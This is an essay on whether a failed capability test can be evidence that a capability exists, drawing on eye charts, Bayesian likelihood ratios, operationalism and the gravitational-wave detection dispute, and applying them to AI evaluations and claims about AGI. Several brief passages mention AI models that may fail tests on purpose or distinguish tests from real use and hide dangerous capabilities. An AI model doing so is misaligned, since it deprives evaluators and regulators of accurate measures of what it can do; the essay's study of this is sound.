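# Whether the failure of a capability test can be evidence that the capability exists

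## What it means for a measure of a capability to fail

A capability is something that a subject (a person, animal or machine) can do under suitable conditions, even if it does not do it on a given occasion. Nobody observes a capability directly, so people treat test results as signs of it. A test fails when the subject scores badly or when the testers find that the test does not work. What to conclude from such a failure is an old problem in psychology and medicine and a newer one in artificial intelligence.

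In June 2026, Mark Pesce of the University of Sydney argued in *Quacks, Ergo Duck* that the failure of AI evaluations, the tests developers and governments use to gauge what AI systems can do, is itself proof that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is, roughly, an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Pesce, psychologists have struggled for 150 years to measure general intelligence in people, and AI evaluators now struggle for the same reasons because they are trying to measure the same thing. In *Evaluating Intelligence*, a longer essay from the same month, Pesce described a threshold that machines cross when testing them becomes as hard as testing humans.

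### An eye chart and its properties

A measure is a procedure whose result people read as showing how much of a capability someone has. An optician's letter chart, for example, measures sharp sight. The patient reads rows of shrinking letters, and the optician notes the smallest row the patient gets right. AI evaluations have the same parts under other names. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list parts that include the capability, the task, the subject, the conditions under which the subject works, and the metric that turns its outputs into a number. They warn that evaluators who confuse the metric with the quality it stands for can no longer ask whether the metric suits that quality.

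Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same subject the same result when repeated. In *Comparison of best corrected visual acuity estimates between a custom-made digital chart*, researchers tested 42 people twice, typically three days apart, on the chart that eye researchers treat as standard. The differences between the two visits had a standard deviation of 0.09, on a scale where one row of letters is worth 0.1. A patient whose score changes by about a row between visits may therefore have had no change in sight. The older Snellen charts are probably less reliable because, according to *Magnitude of Visual Acuity Change with ETDRS versus Snellen Testing*, they differ from maker to maker and examiners use them without a fixed protocol.

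Validity is the degree to which a test's results depend on the property the testers want to measure. An eye chart in a badly lit room can be very reliable but have little validity, because the dim light gives everybody the same poor score every time. Validity also depends on what the testers want to know. The standard chart measures sharpness of vision well but the health of the eye poorly. *Low-Contrast High-Pass Visual Acuity Might Help to Detect Glaucoma Damage*, for example, describes 20 glaucoma patients who read the standard chart at the normal level or better.

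Anka Reuel, in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, makes the same point about GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%, as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. A customer might read the score as a sign that the model can write a research paper or help with school homework. These are very different claims, and Reuel doubts that the questions support even Anthropic's claim.

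Two more terms describe how often a test is wrong. Sensitivity is the probability that someone who has the capability passes, and specificity is the probability that someone who lacks it fails. Suppose a licensing office tests would-be drivers with an eye chart. If 95 of every 100 people who see well enough pass, the sensitivity is 95%. If 90 of every 100 who don't see well enough fail, the specificity is 90%. The five wrongly failed might include a man who never learned the alphabet, and the ten wrongly passed might include people who memorised the letters in the queue. Doctors usually test for a disease rather than an ability, so they use the two terms the other way round. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) has terms for perfect specificity and perfect sensitivity in tests of a system's outputs. It calls a test "sound" if it passes only outputs that meet the intended goal, and "complete" if it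 passes all of them.

### How a score and a capability come apart

Someone can have a capability that a test did not show. Philosophers since G. E. Moore, early in the twentieth century, have explained this by saying that a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. Similarly, an AI model can do X if there are some conditions, such as a certain wording of the request, under which it would reliably succeed when it tried. Trying does not have to involve an inner life. A model counts as trying to add two numbers if its answer changes when the numbers change but not when only the phrasing does.

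On this account, a low score can have causes other than a missing capability. A patient may do badly on an eye test because they didn't try or because the room was dark. A high score can also occur without the capability. A patient who has memorised the chart can recite it without seeing the letters, which a test with new letters would reveal. A model that follows an instruction to answer "12" to every question will get 5 + 7 right without doing the addition.

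Testers can sometimes find the cause of a failure by changing the test conditions. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) describes a way to do this for models that handle both images and text, on tasks where each step builds on earlier ones. The experimenters give the model the correct results of the earlier steps. If it then does much better on the step being tested, errors from the earlier steps were hurting its performance. If it still does badly, it probably cannot do that step.

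The word "reliably" in the definition leaves room for disagreement. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that attempts each of ten tasks four times. At its best, it solves nine tasks on every attempt. In one kind of decline, it solves six tasks every time and the other four never, so it has lost the ability to do three tasks. In another, it still solves each of the nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, so it can do everything it did before, but less reliably. Either decline can produce a pass rate of 60%.

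Even a long run of failures cannot rule out a small chance of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as beyond a model when its chance of a correct solution is negligible, and calculates what 128 straight failures establish. A model that succeeds with probability *p* will fail 128 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^128, which drops to 5% only when *p* reaches about 2.3%. The model might therefore still succeed about once in 43 attempts. That rate is negligible for a spelling test, but it may be high enough for breaking into a hospital's network.

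Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm objected to conditional accounts of ability in the 1960s on the grounds that someone may be unable even to try. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, still regards this well-known objection as powerful. Suppose developers trained a model so thoroughly against writing hate speech that no request could get it to try. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, yet most people would say that the model can no longer write hate speech. The objection seems right for this extreme case, but it does not apply to a model that refuses one wording and complies with another, because that model can still try.

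### Negative results and test breakdowns

"Failure" can refer to two observations that support different conclusions. A negative result, taken at face value, indicates that the capability is absent or low. A test breakdown is the discovery that the measure does not track the capability, whatever score it gave.

Suppose a patient reads only the top two rows of an eye chart. If the chart and the light are good, the optician has reason to think that the patient sees poorly. But if the printer smudged everything below the second row, the low score is no evidence of poor sight, since a patient with excellent eyes would have got it too. The smudge is no evidence of excellent eyes either, so the optician is left with whatever seemed likely before the test. A faulty test can also make a good score uninformative. If the patient reads every row, and the optician then learns that the chart had been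 hanging in the waiting room, where the patient could have memorized it, the optician loses a reason to think the patient's sight is sharp but gains no reason to think it is poor.

Some breakdowns are informative because the capability itself helps cause them. The near-vision test in the NIH Toolbox, a set of standard health tests from the US National Institutes of Health, does not score anything finer than 20/20, which counts as normal vision. The test otherwise works well. *Near vision assessment for adults using the NIH Toolbox* reports a test–retest coefficient of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect, and a correlation of 0.79 with the standard chart. But it cannot distinguish exceptional sight from normal sight, and it fails for people with exceptional sight because they see so well. A smudged chart, by contrast, would be smudged however well the person being tested could see. Whether a breakdown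 is evidence of a capability therefore depends on whether it was more likely to happen if the capability was present.

The answer varies with the way in which the measure fails, and five ways come up again and again:

1. Low scores from able subjects: a subject who has the capability does badly because of the instructions, the conditions or some unrelated demand, like the driver who sees perfectly well and cannot read.
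2. Scores at the top of the scale: so many subjects come near the maximum that the test no longer separates them, which testers call saturation.
3. Deliberate failure: the subject could do better and chooses not to, like a conscript who misreads the chart to stay out of the army.
4. No agreed test: experts use the same word, "intelligence" for instance, and cannot agree on what observation would show that someone has it.
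5. No separating test: testers look for a task that one group finds easy and another finds hard, such as humans and machines, and do not find one.

### Absent, present, or neither

People who trust a test tend to conclude from a failure that the capability is absent. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this view of a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. It holds that failing to solve the puzzles shows that a system is not AGI, but that solving them would not show that it is. This credits the test with almost perfect sensitivity while claiming little for its specificity. Later models scored far above o3's 3%, but under the post's rule even a pass leaves open whether a system is AGI.

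People who build and criticise tests more often think that nothing follows from a test's failure. Reuel regards the faults of AI benchmarks as faults in the instrument, which researchers know how to repair, at least in part. In *Why Evals are Hard*, a third essay from June 2026, Pesce (2026) drew only the weaker conclusion that regulators lack reliable measures of what they mean to regulate. An uninformative test can still matter a good deal to what people do. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies did not need to believe that the models had this capability in order to act.

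Pesce is drawn to the conclusion that the capability is present, and so are people who suspect concealment. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Someone worried about this may start to treat a test that finds no dangerous capability as evidence that the model is hiding one. Others believe, without relying on failed tests, that human-level AI has arrived. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, describes a *Nature* article by Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks that reaches that conclusion from the breadth and depth of what the systems can do.

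### If the capability is only what the test measures

All of this assumes that a capability is distinct from the test for it. Operationalism rejects that assumption, holding that a property is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. The view began in the laboratory of the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman, who produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), so Bridgman had to devise new ones and ask what "pressure" meant where no gauge could measure it. Bridgman wrote in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that by a concept we mean "nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, length measured by rod and length measured by light beam are strictly two concepts, and there is no concept without an operation. Bridgman therefore called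 Newton's phrase "absolute time" meaningless, rather than saying that absolute time does not exist.

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test". He deliberately chose this narrow definition as a starting point, until further observation allowed a wider one. In his view, competent army surgeons who had scored low had the skill and knowledge for their work but less of what the tests test, and had presumably become competent later than others. A critic of the tests would say instead that they had missed the surgeons' intelligence. A few months before Boring's article, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) had objected in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that an intelligence test is nothing like a foot rule, because people have learned to isolate length, unlike intelligence, wherever they find it, in soldiers or in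 bricks.

For a strict operationalist, a low score on a capability test simply is a low capability. The test cannot fail to measure the capability, because the capability is nothing more than what the test measures. On this view, without an agreed test for general intelligence, asking whether a machine has it is as meaningless as asking for the absolute time.

The standard objection to defining a capability by its test is that this makes every test valid by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Donald Gillies, explains that if the method of measurement exhausts the concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether the method is valid. Yet people constantly ask this, and they throw out smudged eye charts. Carl Hempel added that a new concept for every procedure would multiply concepts without end, so that two charts with different letters would measure two kinds of sight. Even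 B. F. Skinner, who was skeptical of unobservable mental states, wrote in *Cumulative Record* that Bridgman's formula "cannot be taken literally". By 1938 Bridgman had conceded that it went too far when taken out of context.

Later psychologists kept operational definitions as provisional tools. They name the test they are using and leave open how well it works. Bridgman's rule that a new procedure should give the same results as the old one wherever both can be used is also still useful. An optician who replaces a smudged eye chart with a clean one expects the two to agree on the top rows, and would be puzzled if they did not. A strict operationalist would have no reason to be puzzled, because on that view the two charts measure different things.

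## How much a failed test should change a belief

If a capability is more than the score on its test, the score is only evidence about the capability, and evidence can be strong or weak. A failed eye test should change an optician's belief about a patient's eyesight more if she trusts the chart than if she suspects a smudge. Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much more.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

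The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 (four to one). With odds, Bayes' rule for updating a belief is a single multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before it × P(observation | present) ÷ P(observation | absent)

Here P(observation | present) is the probability of making the observation if the capability is present. The result of the division is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the probability that the capability is present, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

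At the licensing office described earlier, 5% of applicants who see well enough fail the eye test, and so do 90% of those who don't. A fail therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.06. If the examiner was 80% sure that an applicant could see well enough, a fail cuts the odds from 4 to about 0.22, a probability of 18%. If the applicant is a working airline pilot and the examiner was 99% sure, the same fail only lowers the probability to 85%, and the examiner will probably check for a problem with the lighting. So people who agree on how reliable a test is may still draw opposite conclusions from a fail because they started with different beliefs about the capability.

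Under the Law of Likelihood, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The starting odds of the hypotheses don't affect this ratio. In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober used this law to examine the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

### Whether absence of evidence is evidence of absence

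The slogan goes back to a nineteenth-century quarrel about boulders, according to Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* Henry Howorth saw no sign of the debris that a glacier piles up at its front, so he suggested that Danish pirates, rather than a glacier, had brought certain foreign rocks to England, as anchors. In 1895 the geologist Thomas Sheppard answered with the slogan, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence when he denied that the sea had once covered the land. He reasoned that the sea would have left traces all over the country, and geologists had found very few.

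Sober's argument explains why Bell could reason this way. If capable subjects are more likely than incapable ones to pass a test, they are less likely to fail it, since the chances of passing and failing add up to 100%. The likelihood ratio of a fail is therefore below 1, and a fail is evidence that the capability is absent. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, uses the term "risk principle" for the general rule that any experiment that could confirm a hypothesis could also disconfirm it.

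However, a fail may be very weak evidence against the capability. If a test is so hard that only 10% of capable subjects and 1% of incapable ones pass, someone who was 50% sure that a subject had the capability should be 91% sure after a pass but still 48% sure after a fail. Sober thinks the slogan survives because of cases like this, where the difference is so small that treating it as zero seems harmless. If 99% of capable subjects passed instead of 10%, a fail would lower the same person's confidence from 50% to 1%.

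Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, derives Sober's conclusion from Bayes' rule and states its conditions. The searcher must not already be certain of the hypothesis. The thing sought must be more likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true, and the searcher must consider everything else they know. They must also have looked for it. If nobody has checked a drug for side effects, the lack of reports is not even slight evidence that it has none.

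Brewer objects that scientists sometimes draw conclusions from the absence of evidence that they had little chance of finding. Certain rocks, which some geologists think form only where plate tectonics is at work, are almost entirely missing from before about a billion years ago. Some geologists infer that the present movement of the plates began around then, although geological traces that old are scarce in general. Brewer defends these geologists because their inference prompts colleagues to investigate whether such rocks would have survived. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't make the conclusion more probable before someone has done it.

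### Strevens's defence of the slogan

Strevens accepts Sober's arithmetic but thinks that the slogan can still be true if "evidence" means objective evidence, whose strength scientists can agree on. Suppose an expedition looks for fossils of an animal midway between two species and finds none. If the animal never existed, the chance of finding nothing is 100%. If it did exist, the chance depends on where it lived, how its remains might have turned to fossils, and whether the expedition dug in the right place. In symbols, with *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for the different possible circumstances:

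P(no fossil | existed) = P(no fossil | existed and *a*₁) × P(*a*₁) + P(no fossil | existed and *a*₂) × P(*a*₂) + …

Scientists who assign different probabilities to the circumstances will get different likelihood ratios. They will all agree that the failed search counts against the animal's existence, but Strevens considers this agreement worthless without some agreement on how much. Nobody can tell whether to conclude that the animal never existed or that the expedition should have dug for longer. In contrast, everyone agrees that finding a fossil settles the matter, because the chance of finding the fossil of an animal that never existed is zero.

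Evaluators are often in the same position when an AI model fails a capability test. How likely a capable model is to fail depends on the wording of the request, the time allowed and the tools supplied, and experts can disagree about all of these. The licensing office can do better than Strevens's fossil hunters because it can give its chart to people whose sight it has already checked in other ways and count how many fail. His objection is therefore strongest when evaluators have no subject known to have the capability.

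The view Strevens constructs implies that no amount of fruitless searching is scientific evidence against a thing's existence unless the search has covered every place the thing could be. He calls this "a rather extreme doctrine" and suspects it goes a little too far.

### Arguments from ignorance

Logic textbooks have long listed the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy, as in the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Yet doctors reason in much the same way when they call a drug safe because no trial has found side effects. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook examples are weak but not unsound.

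Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, work out when arguments from negative evidence are strong. Suppose a test for toxicity detects 90% of toxic drugs and clears 95% of harmless ones, and half the drugs tested are toxic. A drug that tests positive is then toxic with probability 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05), or 95%. A drug that tests negative is harmless with probability 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10), or 90%. The negative argument is a little weaker than the positive one but still good. The argument for ghosts is bad because people doubt that any test could detect a ghost and already thought ghosts unlikely.

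The ghost argument also differs from the drug argument in moving from a failure to show that something is absent to the conclusion that it is present. Someone who believed in AGI because no test had ruled it out would be reasoning the same way. Hahn and colleagues argue that even this kind of argument can be reasonable. In their example, the organiser of a staff picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is no reason to expect him if nobody has replied yet, but if everybody has replied, he must be coming. In between, confidence should grow with the number of replies, because if Smith weren't coming, he would be increasingly likely to have said so.

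Experiments suggest that people see this. Hahn and colleagues asked 72 undergraduates to rate short arguments from 0 to 10. The argument that a book must be on the library shelf because the catalogue did not list it as absent averaged 6.2. The more ordinary argument, that the book was not there because the catalogue did not list it as present, averaged 4.0. In a separate experiment with 73 students and staff, arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.6 and those from unreliable sources 3.2, while positive and negative arguments differed much less (4.5 and 4.3). These ratings show only what people find convincing, but they fit the calculation, in which the form of an argument matters less than how likely the silence would be if the conclusion were false.

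### A test that may not work

Stephens describes someone who finds no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Normally this is evidence that no bear has visited. But if the person's friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, there will be none whether or not a bear visited, so their absence is not evidence. People who give capability tests are usually between these two cases, because they suspect that a test is broken but aren't sure.

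Let *v* be the probability that the test works, *s* its sensitivity when it works and *q* its specificity when it works. Suppose also that a broken test always reads negative, and that it is equally likely to be broken whether the capability is present or absent. A capable subject can then get a negative result in two ways. Either the test works and misses the capability, which has probability *v*(1 − *s*), or the test is broken, which has probability 1 − *v*. An incapable subject gets one if the test works and gives the right answer, or again if it is broken. So:

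P(negative | present) = *v*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *v*)

P(negative | absent) = *vq* + (1 − *v*)

Here are the results for a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, with someone who starts out 50% sure that the capability is present:

| Chance that the test works | P(negative \| present) | P(negative \| absent) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 10% |
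| 80% | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 23% |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 45% |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

As doubt about the test grows, the ratio rises towards 1 but never passes it. Someone who completely distrusts the test learns nothing from a negative result, like the optician with the smudged chart, so even then the result isn't evidence that the capability exists.

The negative result should also make them trust the test less. If the test has an 80% chance of working, the overall probability of a negative is 0.62, of which 0.20 comes from broken tests. A negative therefore raises the probability that the test is broken from 20% to 32%. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann use networks of linked probabilities to study such problems, and they compare remedies such as repeating a measurement and calibrating the instrument.

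However, doubt about the test does not weaken a positive result. A broken test never reads positive in this example, so the probability of a positive is *vs* if the capability is present and *v*(1 − *q*) if it is absent. The *v* cancels, and the ratio of the two probabilities is 18 however doubtful the test was. Strevens finds a similar cancellation for fossils. The chance that an expedition will find the remains of an animal that did exist drops out of the calculation when the expedition finds them, but not when it finds nothing. If a test instead breaks by giving false positives, as an eye chart might if patients could memorise it in the waiting room, doubt about the test weakens its positive results but not its negative ones.

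### When a breakdown is evidence of the capability

The table assumes that the test is equally likely to be broken whether or not the capability is present. Without that assumption, the discovery that a test is broken has a likelihood ratio of its own:

P(broken | present) ÷ P(broken | absent)

A breakdown is evidence for the capability only if tests break more often when the capability is present than when it is absent.

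Suppose the friend at the cabin sweeps the snow only after a bear has left tracks in it. The lack of tracks still isn't evidence either way, but broom marks would be excellent evidence of a bear. If the friend sweeps every morning out of habit, broom marks aren't evidence of a bear.

Suppose a test breaks half the time when a subject has the capability and a tenth of the time when the subject lacks it. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. Someone who was 20% sure of the capability had odds of 0.25. On learning that the test is broken, they should move to odds of 1.25, a probability of about 56%. If the test breaks half the time in both cases, or a tenth of the time in both, the ratio is 1 and they should stay at 20%. If the original two figures are swapped, they should drop to about 5%.

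How much the belief should change depends on exactly what the person has learned. Assume the same breakdown chances of 0.5 for capable subjects and 0.1 for incapable ones, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95. If the person hears only that the result was negative, the probability of that result is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5, or 0.55, for a capable subject and 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1, or about 0.96, for an incapable one. The ratio is 0.58, so belief falls from 20% to about 13%. If someone then opens up the test and finds it broken, belief rises to 56%. With the other numbers unchanged, a negative result alone could favour the capability only if the test broke for more than 95% of capable subjects.

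### The price of counting a breakdown as evidence

If finding that a test is broken would raise someone's belief that a capability exists, finding that the test is working properly must lower it. Before the test is examined, both findings are possible, and the person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs that would follow from each, weighted by how likely each finding is.

The rule takes its name from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, but it is older. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, trace it through work by Michael Goldstein and Bas van Fraassen in the 1980s, and show that it follows directly from the law of total probability. In their example, an analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that a process succeeds exactly half the time and that it has an unknown success rate. After five successes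 in a row, the analyst gives the second possibility a probability of 84%. The next trial has an 80% chance of succeeding, which would raise that probability to 90%, and a 20% chance of failing, which would lower it to 60%. When the rise and the fall are weighted by their chances, they cancel exactly.

Yudkowsky takes an example of breaking the rule from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The courts took a wicked life as proof of witchcraft, and also took a virtuous one as proof, on the grounds that witches try to seem virtuous. But if virtue makes it more likely that a woman is a witch, wickedness must make it less likely. Likewise, Earl Warren in 1942 called the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans an ominous sign. To be consistent, he would have had to find an act of sabotage reassuring.

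In the example with breakdown chances of 0.5 and 0.1, the test has an overall 18% chance of being broken. Learning that it is broken raises the belief from 20% to 56%, so learning that it works must lower the belief, to about 12% before anyone reads the score. A pass on the working test would then raise it to 71%, and a fail would lower it to just over 1%.

To be consistent in treating failed evaluations as evidence of AGI, Pesce would have to say that if evaluators had announced in June 2026 that their tests worked well, he would have become less confident of AGI before seeing any scores. A believer could accept this by arguing that chess ability is easy to measure because it is so narrow, and that a test that keeps working is therefore a sign that the system has not outgrown it. But the believer would then have to count every improvement in the science of testing as evidence against AGI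 until the results came in.

Most people would probably not lower their estimate that AGI exists just because evaluators had built a good test. They would say that whether evaluators build a good test depends mainly on their skill and budget, and that a good test is no evidence about a machine that hasn't taken it yet. This position is sensible, but it implies a likelihood ratio close to 1, so anyone who holds it cannot treat a broken test as evidence of AGI either.

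Someone who expected the tests to break anyway should also change their belief very little when one does. If AI tests break 99% of the time when the capability is present and 95% when it is absent, a broken test raises a 20% belief that the capability is present to less than 21%.

### Where the numbers come from

The licensing office can count how many people with good sight fail its test, but nobody can count how often systems with general intelligence fail AI tests, because people don't agree on which systems, if any, have it. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) treats the probabilities in such arguments as degrees of belief, so a person can supply them without counting anything. The calculation then shows what someone with those beliefs ought to conclude, but it can't show that the beliefs are right.

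Strevens's complaint about subjective evidence is even more serious here than it was for fossils. His fossil hunters agreed that an empty-handed expedition was evidence against the animal's existence. When a test breaks down, people can disagree about whether to raise or lower their belief in the capability, as well as by how much. Suppose two people both start out 20% confident that a system has the capability, and both think the test has a 50% chance of breaking down if it does. If the first person puts the chance of a breakdown without the capability at 10%, a breakdown should raise their confidence to 56%. If the second thinks that tests of less capable systems break down more often, and puts that chance at 70%, it should lower theirs to 15%.

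A person can work backwards from the belief they would end up with. Getting to an even chance takes a likelihood ratio of 4 if they start at 20%, and a ratio of 19 if they start at 5%. Someone starting at 5% can then ask whether they really believe that tests break 19 times as often when the capability is present as when it is absent. Older AI systems that everyone agrees lacked general intelligence could help with the denominator, since the share of their tests that broke would give a rough figure for how often tests break when the capability is absent.

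The bottom half also depends on which rival explanations a person considers. "The capability is absent" covers many different situations, and tests may break often in some of them and rarely in others. Suppose an AI system is one of three things:

- a general intelligence, for which tests break 50% of the time
- a narrower system that has never seen the test questions, for which they break 10% of the time
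- a narrower system that learned the questions from its training data, for which they break 90% of the time

A breakdown favours general intelligence over a system that never saw the questions by a factor of 5, but favours a system that learned them over general intelligence by a factor of 1.8. Someone who compares general intelligence only with the unexposed system will therefore see the breakdown as impressive evidence for general intelligence. Leaked questions are a realistic possibility, since Pesce himself says that MMLU, a widely used AI benchmark, became useless in about two years as its questions entered training data.

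Suppose the probability is 20% that the system has general intelligence, 16% that it had learned the questions, and 64% that the third possibility is true. After a breakdown, the probability of general intelligence rises to 32%, so the breakdown is evidence for it. But the probability that the system had learned the questions rises to 47%, making it the most likely of the three explanations.

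## Finding out whether the test or the capability is missing

An insensitive test and a missing capability can give the same result, so researchers need a way to tell them apart. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the possible explanations for a failed prediction when a test is meant to measure a construct, a property such as anxiety or intelligence that nobody observes directly. Suppose a psychologist predicts that students will score higher on a new anxiety questionnaire on the morning of an exam, and they don't. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, the questionnaire may not measure anxiety, the theory that exams make students anxious may be wrong, or the study may have been flawed, for example because students had heard a rumour that the exam was cancelled.

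A flaw in an experiment's design can make a discovery impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes a detector that originally recorded only collisions that produced a muon, a heavy relative of the electron. Physicists later wanted to find weak neutral currents, a kind of particle interaction that doesn't produce a muon. The detector would have missed every one until the experimenters changed the setting.

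### Sharing out the blame

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis predicts nothing by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and nothing is interfering with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* puts this in symbols. If a hypothesis *h* and background assumptions *b* together imply an observation *e*, and *e* doesn't happen, then *h* or *b* is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. In a capability test, *h* is the claim that the subject has the capability, and *b* includes the assumptions that the subject understood the task and was trying, and that the test was sensitive enough.

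Probability theory can go further than logic. Suppose the psychologist was 90% sure of the theory about exams, 70% sure of the questionnaire and 95% sure of the study's design. Suppose also that these doubts are independent, and that the prediction fails whenever any of the three is at fault. The chance that all three are sound is 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 60%, so the prediction had a 40% chance of failing. Once it fails, each doubt becomes two and a half times as large. The theory is now wrong with a probability of 25%, the questionnaire with 75% and the design with 12%. (These add up to more than 100% because more than one can be at fault.)

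The result therefore counts mostly against whatever was least certain beforehand. But the psychologist can change this by giving the questionnaire to patients being treated for severe anxiety. These patients are a positive control, meaning subjects known to have a property who are used to check that a test can detect it. If their high scores convince the psychologist that the questionnaire works, the students' original scores count heavily against the theory, and the probability that it is wrong rises from 25% to 69%.

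### The experimenters' regress

Positive controls are hard to find for something nobody has ever detected. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. In the 1960s Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect them with large aluminium bars, hung in a vacuum and fitted with crystals that turned vibrations into electrical signals. He looked for vibrations that appeared in two distant bars at once, since a passing lorry would shake only one.

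In 1969 Weber announced that he was detecting gravitational waves about seven times a day, according to Feiten's slides on the dispute, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, by the philosopher of physics Allan Franklin (2010), puts this at about 1,000 times the rate physicists expected from calculations based on Einstein's theory. Six other groups looked for the waves and found nothing. Weber rejected all six experiments as faulty, and Feiten notes that Weber's critics also found fault with five of them.

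The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed the physicists, thought this dispute was circular and called the problem the experimenters' regress. A good detector gives the right result, but the right result was several waves a day if Weber was right and none if the critics were. Physicists therefore could not judge the detectors by their results without first deciding whether the waves were there. According to Collins, they relied instead on things like a scientist's reputation, personality and university.

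Collins had earlier studied a physicist who struggled to build a new kind of laser. Everyone agreed on when such a laser was working because it could vaporise concrete, whereas Weber's bars had no equally clear sign that they were working.

Feiten raises a good objection to Collins's conclusion. Scientists may consider a colleague's reputation even when they have scientific reasons, so their mentioning reputation in interviews does not show that they lacked such reasons.

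### Calibrating on a substitute

Franklin argues that Weber's critics did have better evidence. They fed pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, while Weber's analysis method could not pick out such pulses. They also applied Weber's method to their own data and still found no waves. Weber had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. No wave could have caused those, so his method could produce false detections.

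Collins replied that calibration assumes the substitute signal resembles the real one. An electrical pulse pushes on one end of a bar, but a gravitational wave would act on the whole bar. One physicist tried to imitate a real wave more closely by rotating a small bar near his detector, so that the small bar's changing gravity would pull on the detector. In *Paper 3*, Collins says that Weber could have defended his results for longer by refusing to accept the electrical calibration, and could have objected to the rotating bars as well. Collins denies having claimed that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

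Weber offered other defenses of his results, which his critics could test. He suggested that real waves came in longer pulses, which his method of analysis was better suited to detect. Ronald Drever looked for long pulses and found none. Weber also suggested that the bars might store energy that a wave would release, making them far more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Drever spent two months feeding his own detector pulses too weak for it to register, and it never amplified one enough to make it detectable.

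Collins is right that calibration could not force Weber to give in, because Duhem's point applies to calibration as well. But doubt about a substitute signal weakens the evidence from it without eliminating it. Collins and Franklin also disagree less than they seem to, since Franklin accepts that the case is unusual and that in most experiments nobody doubts the substitute. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) takes the middle position that the experimental evidence alone may not have settled the dispute, but that physicists also had good reasons to find one side more credible.

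### Test signals at LIGO

LIGO, the pair of American observatories that made the first direct detection of gravitational waves in 2015, compares the lengths of two long arms at each site by bouncing laser light along them. Its staff regularly test it by moving the mirrors at the ends of the arms to mimic the effect of a passing wave. *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014) reports thousands of these "hardware injections" in the data. A few were blind, meaning the people analysing the data did not know about them.

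*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports that analysts found a blind injection made on 16 September 2010. They calculated that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 7,000 years, and they could not trace it to any fault in the instruments. They learned that it was a test only after this analysis. The search, which covered about 15 months of data, found nothing else.

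The injection showed that the search could find a signal of that strength, so the analysts could use the lack of real detections to set an upper limit on how often pairs of neutron stars or black holes merge. That limit was still 100 to 1,000 times higher than the rate astronomers expected, so the lack of detections was hardly evidence against the theory that predicted the waves.

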